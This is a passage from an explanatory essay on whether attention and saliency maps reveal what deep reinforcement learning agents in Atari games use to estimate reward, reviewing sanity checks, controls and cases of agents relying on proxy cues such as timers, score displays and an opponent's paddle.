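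Their remedy is to record the expected future during training. Alongside each value, the agent keeps what they call a belief map, H(s, a), which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action, with later visits counted for less. After each step, the agent updates both in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

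Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest Q in s′. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the state and action just visited and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward r.

Because the two updates match, we always get exactly Q if we multiply each expected visit in the belief map by the reward for that state and action and add up the results. In the two-move example, the map for going up has one visit to the start and one to the upper path, while the map for going down has one visit to the start and one to the lower path. Both add up to 2, but the maps show that the paths differ.

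The same thing happened in a test on Taxi, a small game in which the agent drives a passenger around a grid. The belief maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, which the Q-values couldn't have revealed.

The exact agreement holds only when the agent stores its values in a table and both the values and the maps start at zero. Neural networks start with random weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, although Yau and colleagues found that the maps still gave a useful approximation. A more serious problem for Atari is that a map over every possible screen would be enormous. The researchers suggest instead recording visits to a short list of concepts that people understand.

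In Ms. Pac-Man, we could record how many cookies and ghosts the agent expects to eat, with the usual discounting. If the value estimate fell from 12.9 to 4.5 and the expected number of cookies fell by the same amount, we would know that the estimate had been forecasting reward from cookies, but not whether the network based that forecast on the cookies or on a clock.

### Why oxygen is the hard case

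In Seaquest, the limited air supply is enough by itself to make the value estimate fall as the tank empties.

Suppose a submarine earns a reward of 1 on every tenth decision by shooting enemies. A full oxygen tank lasts 600 decisions, and oxygen itself earns no reward. One agent has a single life and never surfaces, so its game ends when the oxygen runs out. Another surfaces when its tank is empty, earns nothing for the 60 decisions this takes, and then continues with a full tank.

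| Decisions of oxygen left | V if the agent never surfaces | V if it surfaces when empty |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 5.7 |

Both values fall with the oxygen. For the agent that never surfaces, the formula is the same as in the corridor, with the time left to live in place of the pellets left to eat. This agent's value falls more steeply, even though it has learned nothing about how to refill the tank. The steepness of a fall in the value estimate therefore doesn't measure how well an agent has understood oxygen.

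In the 2021 study, only the agent with both masks learned to refill its oxygen, and it scored more than twice as much as the others on average. Its best game reached 17,150 points. The other three each scored almost the same in every game, with the best of 100 games only about 1% above the average, as one would expect if the same oxygen limit ended every game. Itaya and colleagues show value curves only for their own design. Curves for the other agents would have been useful, because if the estimates of agents that never refill also fall as the tank empties, then the fall doesn't show that an agent has learned what to do about oxygen.

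It is also unclear whether the masks caused the difference. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same split among agents that had no masks and no value estimates. They trained these agents with evolution strategies, which randomly change a network's weights and shift the weights towards the changes that score better. The agents got stuck at a median score of 960 because they went to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air.

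The researchers' explanation is that surfacing means giving up reward for a while, even though it allows much more later. In the submarine example above, when more than about 80 decisions of oxygen remain, surfacing at once is worth less than staying down until the oxygen runs out. An agent that tries surfacing at random will mostly do it too early and get less reward than if it had stayed down. The real game also takes a life if the submarine surfaces without a diver, which discourages surfacing further.

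Conti and colleagues then trained agents to behave differently from earlier agents, and used the score only to pick the best version at the end. The agents in all five runs learned to come up for air, with a median score of 1,044.5. The novelty measure favoured longer games, which probably helped, since a submarine that surfaces for air lasts longer. Agents trained on a mix of novelty and score did better, at 2,329.7. The agents trained on novelty alone show that an agent can learn to refill its tank by exploring enough, without learning from the score that oxygen is valuable.

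Oxygen does earn points in one situation, however. *Seaquest* players get a bonus for the oxygen they have left when they surface, according to the *Seaquest* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the Atari games that researchers use. The summary of the rules in *HackAtari* leaves this out. Zahavy and colleagues add that the submarine must surface with six divers on board to earn the bonus. With fewer, the tank only refills.

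It would therefore be wrong to object that oxygen can't be a score source because it never gives points. The agent with both masks may even have received the bonus. Under the documented rules, enemies are worth 20 points each until the player first surfaces with six divers, and 17,150 is not a multiple of 20. In its best game, then, this agent must have surfaced with six divers at least once. (The best scores of the other three agents, 2,760 and 2,820, are multiples of 20.)

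But the bonus doesn't justify the inference from the falling estimate, because the estimate would fall even without the bonus. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied is an example. It never collected more than two divers, so it can't have earned the oxygen bonus. Yet they found that its value estimates were highly correlated with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies on the screen. The estimates didn't rise when a diver was on board or when the submarine was close to refuelling. Zahavy and colleagues also point out that reward clipping shrinks the bonus even for agents that earn it.

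The six-diver rule suggests a way to distinguish the two explanations. Low oxygen poses little danger to a submarine that is about to surface with six divers, so if the agent's value estimate still depends on the oxygen level then, the bonus is the likely reason. If the estimate depends on oxygen only when the submarine is far from the surface or short of divers, the network has more likely learned that oxygen keeps the submarine alive.

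## What a shrinking attention map can and cannot show

Itaya and colleagues relied on the shrinking value mask to connect the falling value estimate with the cookies. But a map can follow the cookies closely without having anything to do with reward.

### Marking whatever stands out

The mask weight is σ(w · f + b). Suppose one of the features in f is 1 at cells where something stands out from the plain background, and 0 elsewhere. If the mask layer gives this feature a weight of 4 and b is −2, cells with an object get a mask weight of 0.88 and empty cells get 0.12. At the start of a level the whole maze is bright, because every corridor has cookies in it. When half of the cookies are gone, about half of the bright area is gone too. Ghosts and meaningless specks would be just as bright as cookies.

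Networks can have features like this before they have learned anything. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) reports that convolutional networks with random weights can locate objects in images, including several at once, and that the results vary little between sets of random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) offers a partial explanation. A convolutional filter responds the same way throughout a uniform area and differently at an edge, so some saliency maps of even a random layer look like the output of an edge detector. Such a map would probably highlight a small cookie in a plain corridor, because the cookie is nearly all edge.

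Training probably did contribute something to the map in Ms. Pac-Man, since with random weights the cookies would be about as likely to come out darker than the background as brighter. But it need not have contributed anything specific to cookies. Pac-Man, the ghosts and the power pellets are fairly small objects too, and good play depends on where they are. A mask that lets all such objects through would do well enough, and the 2021 paper describes no penalty for letting useless features through. (Itaya and colleagues added one in 2024.)

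Some attention maps are clearly more selective than this. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) describes agents with a multiplying mask much like the one in Mask A3C. In Seaquest, one agent's map lit up in the bottom left corner as soon as a few pixels of a target appeared there, and the agent then turned and shot it. Targets in the upper part of the screen had no such effect, although they presumably stood out just as well. A map that marked anything that stood out would have marked them too. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the value mask at Point 1 was bright over the entire screen, so we cannot tell from it what the mask was selecting for.

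### Comparing with an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test for the concern about edge detectors. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the saliency map for the same image at each stage. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

Plain gradient maps changed, but maps made by guided backpropagation stayed the same even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way and gives cleaner pictures. Other methods gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of the network had lost their trained weights, although the positive and negative values on the map were scrambled. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out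 that in some of these cases a numerical measure could distinguish two maps that looked very similar. Itaya and colleagues compared their maps only by eye.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the same test to five perturbation methods, using DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and 1,000 screens from each game. Most of the maps depended on the learned weights. The main exception was the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. This seems to be because the method adds up changes over all actions; counting only the chosen action largely fixed the problem. The fault shouldn't affect a map for a single value estimate, because there is only one output.

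Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map marks the right pixels. Huber and colleagues also checked whether the pixels a map marks as important really are. They hid the screen, uncovered it bit by bit starting with the marked pixels, and measured how fast the network's output recovered. In one version of this check, on Frostbite and Space Invaders, randomly generated maps were better than all the real ones at finding the pixels behind the choice of action. The results also depended heavily on whether the hidden pixels were replaced with black or random noise.

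Researchers can run the weight test on attention maps too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier with built-in maps and found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights were randomized. Running it on Mask A3C would mean giving the network random weights, showing it the screens from Point 1 and Point 2, and checking whether the marked area still shrinks. This would be quick, but Itaya and colleagues didn't report it in 2021.

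### The missing control

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises an objection to the original test. If an image contains only one object, and that object determines the right answer, a trained and an untrained network may both mark it. The trained network's map is still correct, even though it looks like the untrained network's. Telling the two networks apart by their maps requires a second object in the image that doesn't affect the right answer.

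Yona and Greenfeld made such images by joining pairs of small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name only the object from one group of categories, which included espresso. Maps from an untrained network and from a network trained on ordinary images marked both photographs. Maps from the network trained on the pairs marked only the espresso. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did as well here as the plain gradient method.

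The 2021 study has no equivalent of the baboon. In Ms. Pac-Man, the obvious choice would be dots that look slightly different from cookies, give no points and disappear at the same rate. The agent would have to train with these dots from the start so that it could learn they are worthless. If the value mask then shrank as the dots disappeared, as it does with cookies, the shrinking would not be evidence about reward. If the mask marked the cookies but not the dots, it would reflect something the agent had learned about cookies in particular, though not necessarily that they give points, since eating all of them also ends the level.

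If one dot disappeared whenever Pac-Man ate a cookie, the number of dots would reveal the number of cookies left, and the network could use either count. The dots should disappear as fast as cookies on average, but their starting number and timing should vary at random from level to level, so that counting them helps as little as possible.

### What a mask weight leaves out

Even a mask that picks out cookies and nothing else wouldn't show how much the value estimate depends on them.

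In the formula V = c + Σ M_ij (u_ij · F_ij), a large value of the bracketed term can offset a low mask weight M_ij. A cell with a mask weight of 0.1 and a bracketed term of 20 adds 2 to the estimate, while a cell with a weight of 0.9 and a term of 2 adds only 1.8, although it is much brighter on the map. Training does not particularly discourage such combinations, since only the product affects the output.

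The work of Nikulin and colleagues illustrates how easily the rest of a network can compensate. If all the weights in their mask layer are zero, the mask has the same value, about 0.69, everywhere on the screen. They guessed that agents would do better if this constant were 1, so that the mask would leave the features unchanged by default, but the change made no significant difference. They also tried the mask in different places in the network:

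| Position of the mask | Average score in Ms. Pac-Man | Appearance of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| After the last convolutional layer | 5,421 | Coarse |
| After the first convolutional layer | 4,720 | Less coherent |
| After every convolutional layer | 4,978 | Very blurry |

The scores in each row have a standard deviation of about 1,500, so these differences are small. Agents that play about equally well can therefore have maps that look quite different.

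The position of a bright area is also an unreliable guide to which objects the network is using. A cell's features reflect a patch of the screen and some of its recent history, and the recurrent layer can spread information to neighbouring cells. A bright cell over a cookie may therefore let through information about a nearby ghost. The network could also keep track of cookies that are dark on the map by using the features around Pac-Man.

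Itaya and colleagues pasted a full oxygen gauge into the Seaquest image. The value mask did not mark the whole gauge in the next two frames they show, but it did in the two after that. The gauge was full in all four frames, so the map must also have depended on something else, which could be the agent's memory of earlier frames, the submarine's position or both.

Finally, a sigmoid never reaches zero, so dark cells can still contribute to the estimate, and there may be many of them. For example, suppose a grid has 100 cells and every bracket equals 1. If ten cells have a mask weight of 0.9 and ninety have a weight of 0.1, the bright cells add 9 to the estimate and the dark cells also add 9. Half of the total comes from the dark cells, even though the map would suggest that the network was concentrating on a tenth of the screen.

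### Inverting the mask

Itaya and colleagues did test whether the agents' play depends on their masks. In the trained networks, they replaced the mask M with 1 − M, so that a weight of 0.9 became 0.1 and the reverse, and let the agents play 100 episodes. The results for the agent with both masks were dramatic:

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
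| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |

With the mask inverted, the agent did worse in Ms. Pac-Man than one that presses buttons at random. The mask therefore had not settled at 0.5 everywhere, because inverting such a mask changes nothing.

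But this was the policy mask, and the claim about score sources rests on the value mask. Testing that claim would have required inverting the value mask and checking how much worse V became at predicting the return the agent went on to collect.

Even for the policy, a collapse doesn't show that the bright areas are the important ones, because inverting a meaningless mask could also cause one. If a network's mask were a fixed random pattern of 0.1s and 0.9s, the other weights would adjust to it during training, and the agent might learn to play well. Inverting the mask would then make some features nine times too strong and others nine times too weak, and the agent would probably play terribly.

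A shuffled mask, with the same weights as the real one but in random places, would have been a useful control. If shuffling hurts the score as much as inverting does, the inversion test only shows that an unfamiliar mask disrupts the network. A gentler test would set only the lowest weights to zero. If the map is a good guide to what the network uses, this should change the score very little.

### An agent with a tighter bottleneck

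*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) ran that gentler test on an agent whose design addresses several of these objections. The agent's convolutional and recurrent layers turn the screen into a grid of features. A separate network, which has a memory but no direct access to the grid, produces four queries at each step. Each query produces an attention map whose weights add up to 1. For each map, the agent multiplies the features by the weights and adds up the results over the whole grid to get one short list of numbers. All visual information has to pass through these four lists.

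In Mask A3C, the final layer has separate weights for every cell, so it can make up for a low mask weight in any one cell. In Mott and colleagues' design, the later layers receive only the sum over all cells. The agent still played well with this bottleneck, and its median score over 57 games was about four times the human level.

Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent then achieved 88% of its normal score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. This is good evidence that the agent's play didn't rely much on the dark areas. But the test measured scores, so it isn't direct evidence about the value estimate.

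They also wanted to know whether the agent reacted to what it attended to or had memorised the course of the game. Memorisation is a real possibility in Seaquest, where an agent whose queries never changed did far better than the full design in the same comparison. The researchers attribute this to enemies appearing in a very specific pattern. To test the agent, they pasted into the image a fish coming from the left at the beginning of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the image, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again.

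A memorised routine can't explain this behaviour, so the fish in the image must have influenced the agent's actions. The two moments in the 2021 study show less than this about cookies. But this is a single sequence, and we can't tell from it whether the agent shot at the fish because hits earn points or because fish are dangerous.

Mott and colleagues made the most relevant check of the score-source claim, in Ms. Pac-Man. They used the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to make a saliency map for the value estimate. The estimate was sensitive to places along paths through the maze ahead of Pac-Man, and these places matched one of the agent's four attention maps. So for this agent, unlike for Mask A3C, there is some direct evidence that the value estimate depends on the places the attention map marks. When they repeated this on an agent without attention, its value estimate was mostly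 sensitive to the score displayed on the screen. Two competent agents can evidently base their value estimates in the same game on quite different things.

However, the agent also receives its previous action and previous reward as inputs, which bypass the attention bottleneck. Because the agent has memory, it could in principle count its rewards and estimate how many cookies are left without looking at any.

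Information can also move between grid cells before it reaches the attention maps. Based on the layer sizes that Mott and colleagues list, each cell initially covers a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and the recurrent layer can pass information to the next cell at every step. The grid is 27 cells high, so at 15 decisions a second, something at the top of the screen could affect the features at the bottom in less than two seconds. Nobody has shown that this happens to any great extent. Mott and colleagues caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

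### Whether attention explains an output

Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts and give each word an attention weight. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of how much a word mattered. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that led to almost the same output.

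Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had made alternative weights too easy to find by constructing them separately for each text, whereas a network has to compute its weights for all texts with the same learned rule. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They suggested first checking whether attention is needed at all, by giving every word the same weight and seeing whether the network does any worse.

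Both sides are partly right about the value mask. On a single screen, V is one number and there is a mask weight for every cell, so many masks produce the same V. If the brackets for a cookie cell and a ghost cell both equal 2, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 add 2 to the estimate whichever cell gets the larger weight. In one map the estimate would seem to depend on the cookie, and in the other on the ghost. But Mask A3C computes all its weights with one small filter, so it can't swap them on one screen without affecting other screens.

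The plain A3C agent has no mask, so it comes close to a test of equal weights. It scored almost the same as the agent with only a value mask in Space Invaders and somewhat higher in Ms. Pac-Man. But the agent with both masks scored higher than the agent with only a policy mask in Ms. Pac-Man and much higher in Seaquest, where only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen. The scores therefore don't show whether the value mask is needed. A proper test would compare how accurately the agents predict the return.

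### When the map stays the same

In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information after attention has selected it, using models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They suspected that information about the target object fades in the last layers before the action. Without retraining the models, they blended each of those layers' updates to the network's internal state with the updates before it. The robots' success rate rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points across the main experiments.

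To see what had changed inside one of the models, researchers blanked out the target object in the image and measured how much the internal state in a late layer changed. The relative change was 0.056 in the original model and 0.087 in the modified one, so the modified model had become about 55% more sensitive to the object. As a control, they blanked out the same number of pixels elsewhere, either in one block or scattered, and the effect was much smaller. Yet the modified model's attention maps looked much the same as before, and the share of attention on the object hardly changed.

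On the benchmark used for these measurements, the model's average success rate rose only from 48.2% to 50.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks with altered goals, where the rate rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, and three of the other four groups of tasks got slightly worse. These models are also very different from a small Atari network. But the result is a clear case of a network using an object differently while its attention map shows almost no sign of the change.

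We can construct an extreme version of this on paper for Mask A3C. The mask depends on the features and the mask layer's own weights, but not on the output weights u that come after it. If we reversed the sign of u for every cell, each cookie that raised the value estimate would lower it by the same amount. The estimate would then tend to rise as the cookies disappeared, but the value mask would shrink exactly as before for the same sequence of screens.

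## Agents found relying on something other than the apparent source

The clock reader and the score reader in the corridor were invented examples, but researchers have found trained networks that rely on very similar cues. Some of these cues were easy to spot on a map, while relying on others looked like ordinary good play.

### The timer in Sonic

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, a platform game in which the player runs through each level from left to right, and tested them on 11 new levels. The agents were rewarded for moving right, not for points. Saliency maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues were bright over the timer and score in the top left corner, and over clouds and other scenery.

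None of these earns reward, but they correlate with it. The timer advances as the agent does, and the scenery slides backwards as Sonic runs forwards. The game also always responds to the same moves in the same way, so an agent that can track its progress may not need to detect what is in front of it.

Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard. It still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. This agent couldn't see Sonic, the ground or any enemies, so it must have learned mainly which buttons to press and when.

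To test whether agents relied on the scoreboard, the researchers covered it with a black rectangle during training and measured the average reward on new levels. The reward rose by roughly 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hiding the scoreboard shouldn't have helped if agents trained with it visible had been ignoring it. The effect was modest, perhaps because the agents could still rely on the scenery.

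They also use a simple model to show why training may not get rid of such a cue. Suppose s is a list of numbers that describes the state of the game, and the best action is P s, where P is a fixed matrix. The agent sees two encoded copies of s. The encoding of one copy is the same in every level, like the appearance of Sonic and the enemies. The encoding of the other changes from level to level, like the scenery. In a single training level, the agent can learn to decode both copies, and take a share α of its action from the reliable copy and the rest from the other:

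action = α (P s) + (1 − α) (P s) = P s

In training, the action is correct whatever α is, so the reward doesn't favour any particular value. In a new level the agent decodes the changeable copy wrongly, and only α = 1 still gives the right action. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't remove the part of the policy that relies on the changeable copy. An Atari agent usually trains on one game that hardly varies, so its training is closer to the single level in this model than to 47 different ones.

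### The score display in Seaquest

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell studied reward models, which are networks that predict the reward of a single step. Reward models test whether a network can identify a score source more directly than value estimates do, because they only have to learn when points are scored. The researchers trained the models on the true rewards from an expert agent's games and made maps by blurring patches of the screen. The maps mostly marked the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest.

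The difference comes from when the score display changes. In Seaquest it changes in the same image from which the network has to predict the reward, so the network only needs to notice that some pixels have changed and doesn't have to read the digits. In Breakout it changes one step later, which is too late to help, so the network has to learn something about how the game awards points and work out from the ball and the bricks whether a hit has occurred.

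When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier. This confirms what the maps suggested. But the noisy predictions were still good enough to train a new Seaquest agent:

| Reward used in training | Agent's score, display visible | Agent's score, display removed |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1,746 | 934 |
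| Reward model's predictions | 712 | 540 |

Random play scores less than 100, so the reward model must have learned something about Seaquest besides the display. A map that is brightest over a proxy cue doesn't show that the network uses nothing else. The agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display. Perhaps they had been using it too, like the attention-free Ms. Pac-Man agent that Mott and colleagues examined, but the results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

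Michaud and colleagues found a stranger case in a toy game on an 11-by-11 grid. A goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when it covers the block. The reward model takes as input one picture from before each move and one from after it. It should need the earlier picture, because the agent hides the goal in the later one. But a gradient map showed that the model was sensitive almost entirely to the later picture.

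The researchers guessed that the model had learned to predict a reward whenever no goal was visible, and they tested this by drawing screens that could not occur in the game. With no goal on the screen, the model predicted a reward of about 1. With two goals and the agent on top of one of them, it predicted about 0, and with many goals the prediction was strongly negative. A visible goal lowered the prediction, even though reaching a goal is the only way to earn reward. Predicting a reward when no goal is visible is almost perfectly accurate in the ordinary game, because the goal disappears from view when the agent reaches it.

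### Fewer invaders, higher predictions

Itaya and colleagues saw the value estimate in Space Invaders fall as the invaders disappeared. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model for the same game. Its output was highest when all the invaders were gone and lowest when all were alive.

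Their model never received the game's rewards. It learned from 12 recorded games, ranked from worst to best. In training, it saw a clip from a worse game, A, and a clip from a better one, B, and had to give B the higher total. If S is the sum of the model's outputs over a clip, the training method treats

e^S(B) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B))

as the model's probability that B is better, and adjusts the model to raise it.

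Suppose the model outputs 0.01 for each invader missing from a screen. A clip of 50 screens with 10 invaders missing adds up to 5, and one with 12 missing adds up to 6. The model gives the second clip a 73% chance of being better, without having learned anything about what happens when a shot hits an invader.

This would be a useful rule because of how Brown and colleagues chose the clips. The clip from the better game never started earlier in play than the clip from the worse game. They found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, and pointed out that it encourages outputs that rise as a game progresses. In Space Invaders, progress means fewer invaders. (They had hidden the score and the number of lives, so the model couldn't use those.)

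The model's highest output came from a screen with no invaders and all the defensive walls intact, which was not in any of the games used for training. The lowest came from the start of a game. These outputs make sense as a measure of how well the game has gone so far, but little sense as a prediction of the next reward, because the empty screen has no invaders left to shoot. The output also works as a training signal. New agents trained on it averaged 1,033 points, compared with 600 for the best of the 12 recorded games.

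The maps for these two screens look much like what Itaya and colleagues saw. The map marked the invaders and walls when all the invaders were alive, and only the walls when the invaders were gone. But the output rose when the invaders were gone, whereas in the 2021 study it fell. Brown and colleagues took their maps to suggest that the networks were learning relevant features of the reward. That may be true, but these maps, like the value mask, don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Comparing two extreme screens isn't a controlled test either, and nobody edited the invaders out of an otherwise unchanged screen to see whether the output rose.

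### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents can play the game very well by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

The researchers came across this while building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and the distances between them. A small network learns to play from the list, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree based the agent's move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

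The researchers then looked more closely at the opponent, whose paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

Delfosse and colleagues next made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The scores of the tree-based agents and of ordinary deep networks trained on screen images fell to the level of random play. The edit changed the screen, so one could object that the unfamiliar image simply confused the networks.

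The "lazy enemy" test in *HackAtari* answers this objection by overwriting part of the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it. All three objects remain visible and the ball moves as usual, but the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball when the agent has to catch it.

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Agents trained on the normal game dropped from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the modified game is not too hard to learn. A few human players scored −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in the modified one. They did about as badly in the modified game as the agents trained on the normal game, but the change didn't make them worse. Those agents still scored above random play, which gets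 about −20, so they may have used the ball to some extent.

Before these tests, the saliency maps had looked reassuring because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one might expect for an agent that watches the ball and tries to hit it past the opponent. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they couldn't show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

An earlier map of a different Pong agent gave more reason for suspicion. Greydanus and colleagues found that, as the ball approached, their agent's policy was sensitive to little besides the agent's own paddle. The map was informative because it left out the ball, which any human player would watch. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent, and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

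*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) calls the Pong shortcut "undetectable", and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that only altering the game can expose such shortcuts explicitly. This fairly describes what happened with the deep networks, but Delfosse and colleagues first noticed the problem by reading a decision tree in the unaltered game. Changing the game is now easy. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of modifiable Atari games, includes ready-made options for the lazy opponent, an opponent that moves at random, and a score that always stays at zero.

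The correlation in Pong is unusually strong, and weaker ones may do less harm. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that language models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools learned to choose them based on superficial cues in the prompt. The habit largely disappeared when the correlation between the cue and the task was below about 80%. An Atari network may have a different threshold, but the result suggests that an agent is less likely to rely on a clock that often runs ahead of or behind the cookies than on Pong's opponent.

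### Two attempts at a remedy

Delfosse and colleagues fixed their readable agents by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so an agent doesn't need to see the opponent to win at Pong. This fix works only if someone already knows which object to delete.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, tried something more general. They blacked out everything on the screen except the objects and gave the result to an ordinary convolutional network. In a variant called binary masks, they also replaced each object with a plain white box. The opponent's paddle remained visible in both versions. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, in *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper, report a similar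 experiment with weaker results. The table gives scores for agents trained on normal Pong:

| What the agent receives | Normal Pong, longer paper | Lazy opponent, longer paper | Normal Pong, shorter paper | Lazy opponent, shorter paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen | 21.0 | −4.4 | 15.4 | −10.2 |
| Objects on black | 21.0 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| White boxes on black | 21.0 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 7.2 |
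| List of positions | 21.0 | −21.0 | 18.2 | −17.6 |

Both papers found that the masks helped, but only the longer one found that they nearly solved the problem. It is not obvious why they should help, since the background wasn't the misleading cue. The longer paper's explanation is that a convolutional network most easily combines information from nearby parts of an image, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle while the opponent stays on the far side. In a list of positions, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. This fits the poor results of the agents that received a list, but it doesn't explain why the same kind of network failed on the ordinary screen, where the ball is just as close to the paddle.

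The masks also don't solve the problem in every game. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, agents with masks still did much worse when the researchers changed how the cars move.

### The hint-pixel experiment

To test whether their saliency maps could expose an agent that does well for the wrong reason, Greydanus and colleagues built such an agent. They added a row of pixels at the top of the screen whose brightness showed which move an expert agent rated highest, then trained a network to imitate the expert's choices. A control network received the same training, but with random values in those pixels.

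After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell from their play which ones had used the hints. The maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. The agents with useful hints were sensitive to the hint pixels, and in some frames to the ball as well, while the control agents had to rely on the game itself.

This is good evidence that a saliency map can reveal a proxy cue when the agent's behaviour doesn't. The control makes it more convincing than most of the maps discussed so far, because the pixels were equally conspicuous in both cases and only their usefulness differed. But the test was easy, because the researchers knew where the cue was and had put it outside the field of play. These agents also learned by imitation rather than from reward, so the experiment tested what the policy relied on, not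 what a value estimate had learned about the source of the score.

### Which cues a map can expose

The hint pixels, the Sonic timer and the Seaquest score display are all away from the action. A player has little reason to look at them when choosing a move, so a bright patch there is suspicious. But good players might watch the opponent's paddle in Pong, so a bright patch there could come from an agent aiming past the opponent or from one using the opponent to find the ball.

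An attention map is even less help when the network relies on the right object in the wrong way, because correct and incorrect uses of an object involve the same pixels. The grid-world model depended on the goal, and the Space Invaders model apparently depended on the invaders, but both predicted a higher value when the object was gone. A map also can't show that an agent with a memory is keeping time by counting its own decisions, because the count isn't on the screen.

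The cookies in Ms. Pac-Man are a hard case for the same reason. They give points and show how far the level has progressed, but they could also help a network find Pac-Man. Greydanus and colleagues found that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to be tracking the corridors, whose appearance changes as Pac-Man eats the cookies, instead of Pac-Man or the ghosts. They suggested that the agents were using the corridors as a proxy for Pac-Man's location. These agents played poorly, and the researchers didn't edit the cookies to test the idea. But if a value network used cookies this way, its map could also be bright over corridors that still had cookies, and the bright area could shrink as Pac-Man ate them.

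## Experiments that change the screen or the game

In ordinary play, the number of cookies, the score and the time change together, so watching more games does little to show which one a network uses to predict reward. An experimenter can separate them by setting one by hand.

Take the corridor with 200 pellets again. When 20 pellets are left in ordinary play, the network that counts pellets and the network that reads the clock both give a value of 12.9. Now start a new game with only 20 pellets in the corridor. The pellet reader's estimate is still 12.9, which is correct, but the clock reader's is 20.4, because the clock is at zero. If V is the network's estimate and N is the number of pellets, researchers who study causation would write this as follows:

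- Ordinary play: E[V | N = 20] = 12.9 for both networks
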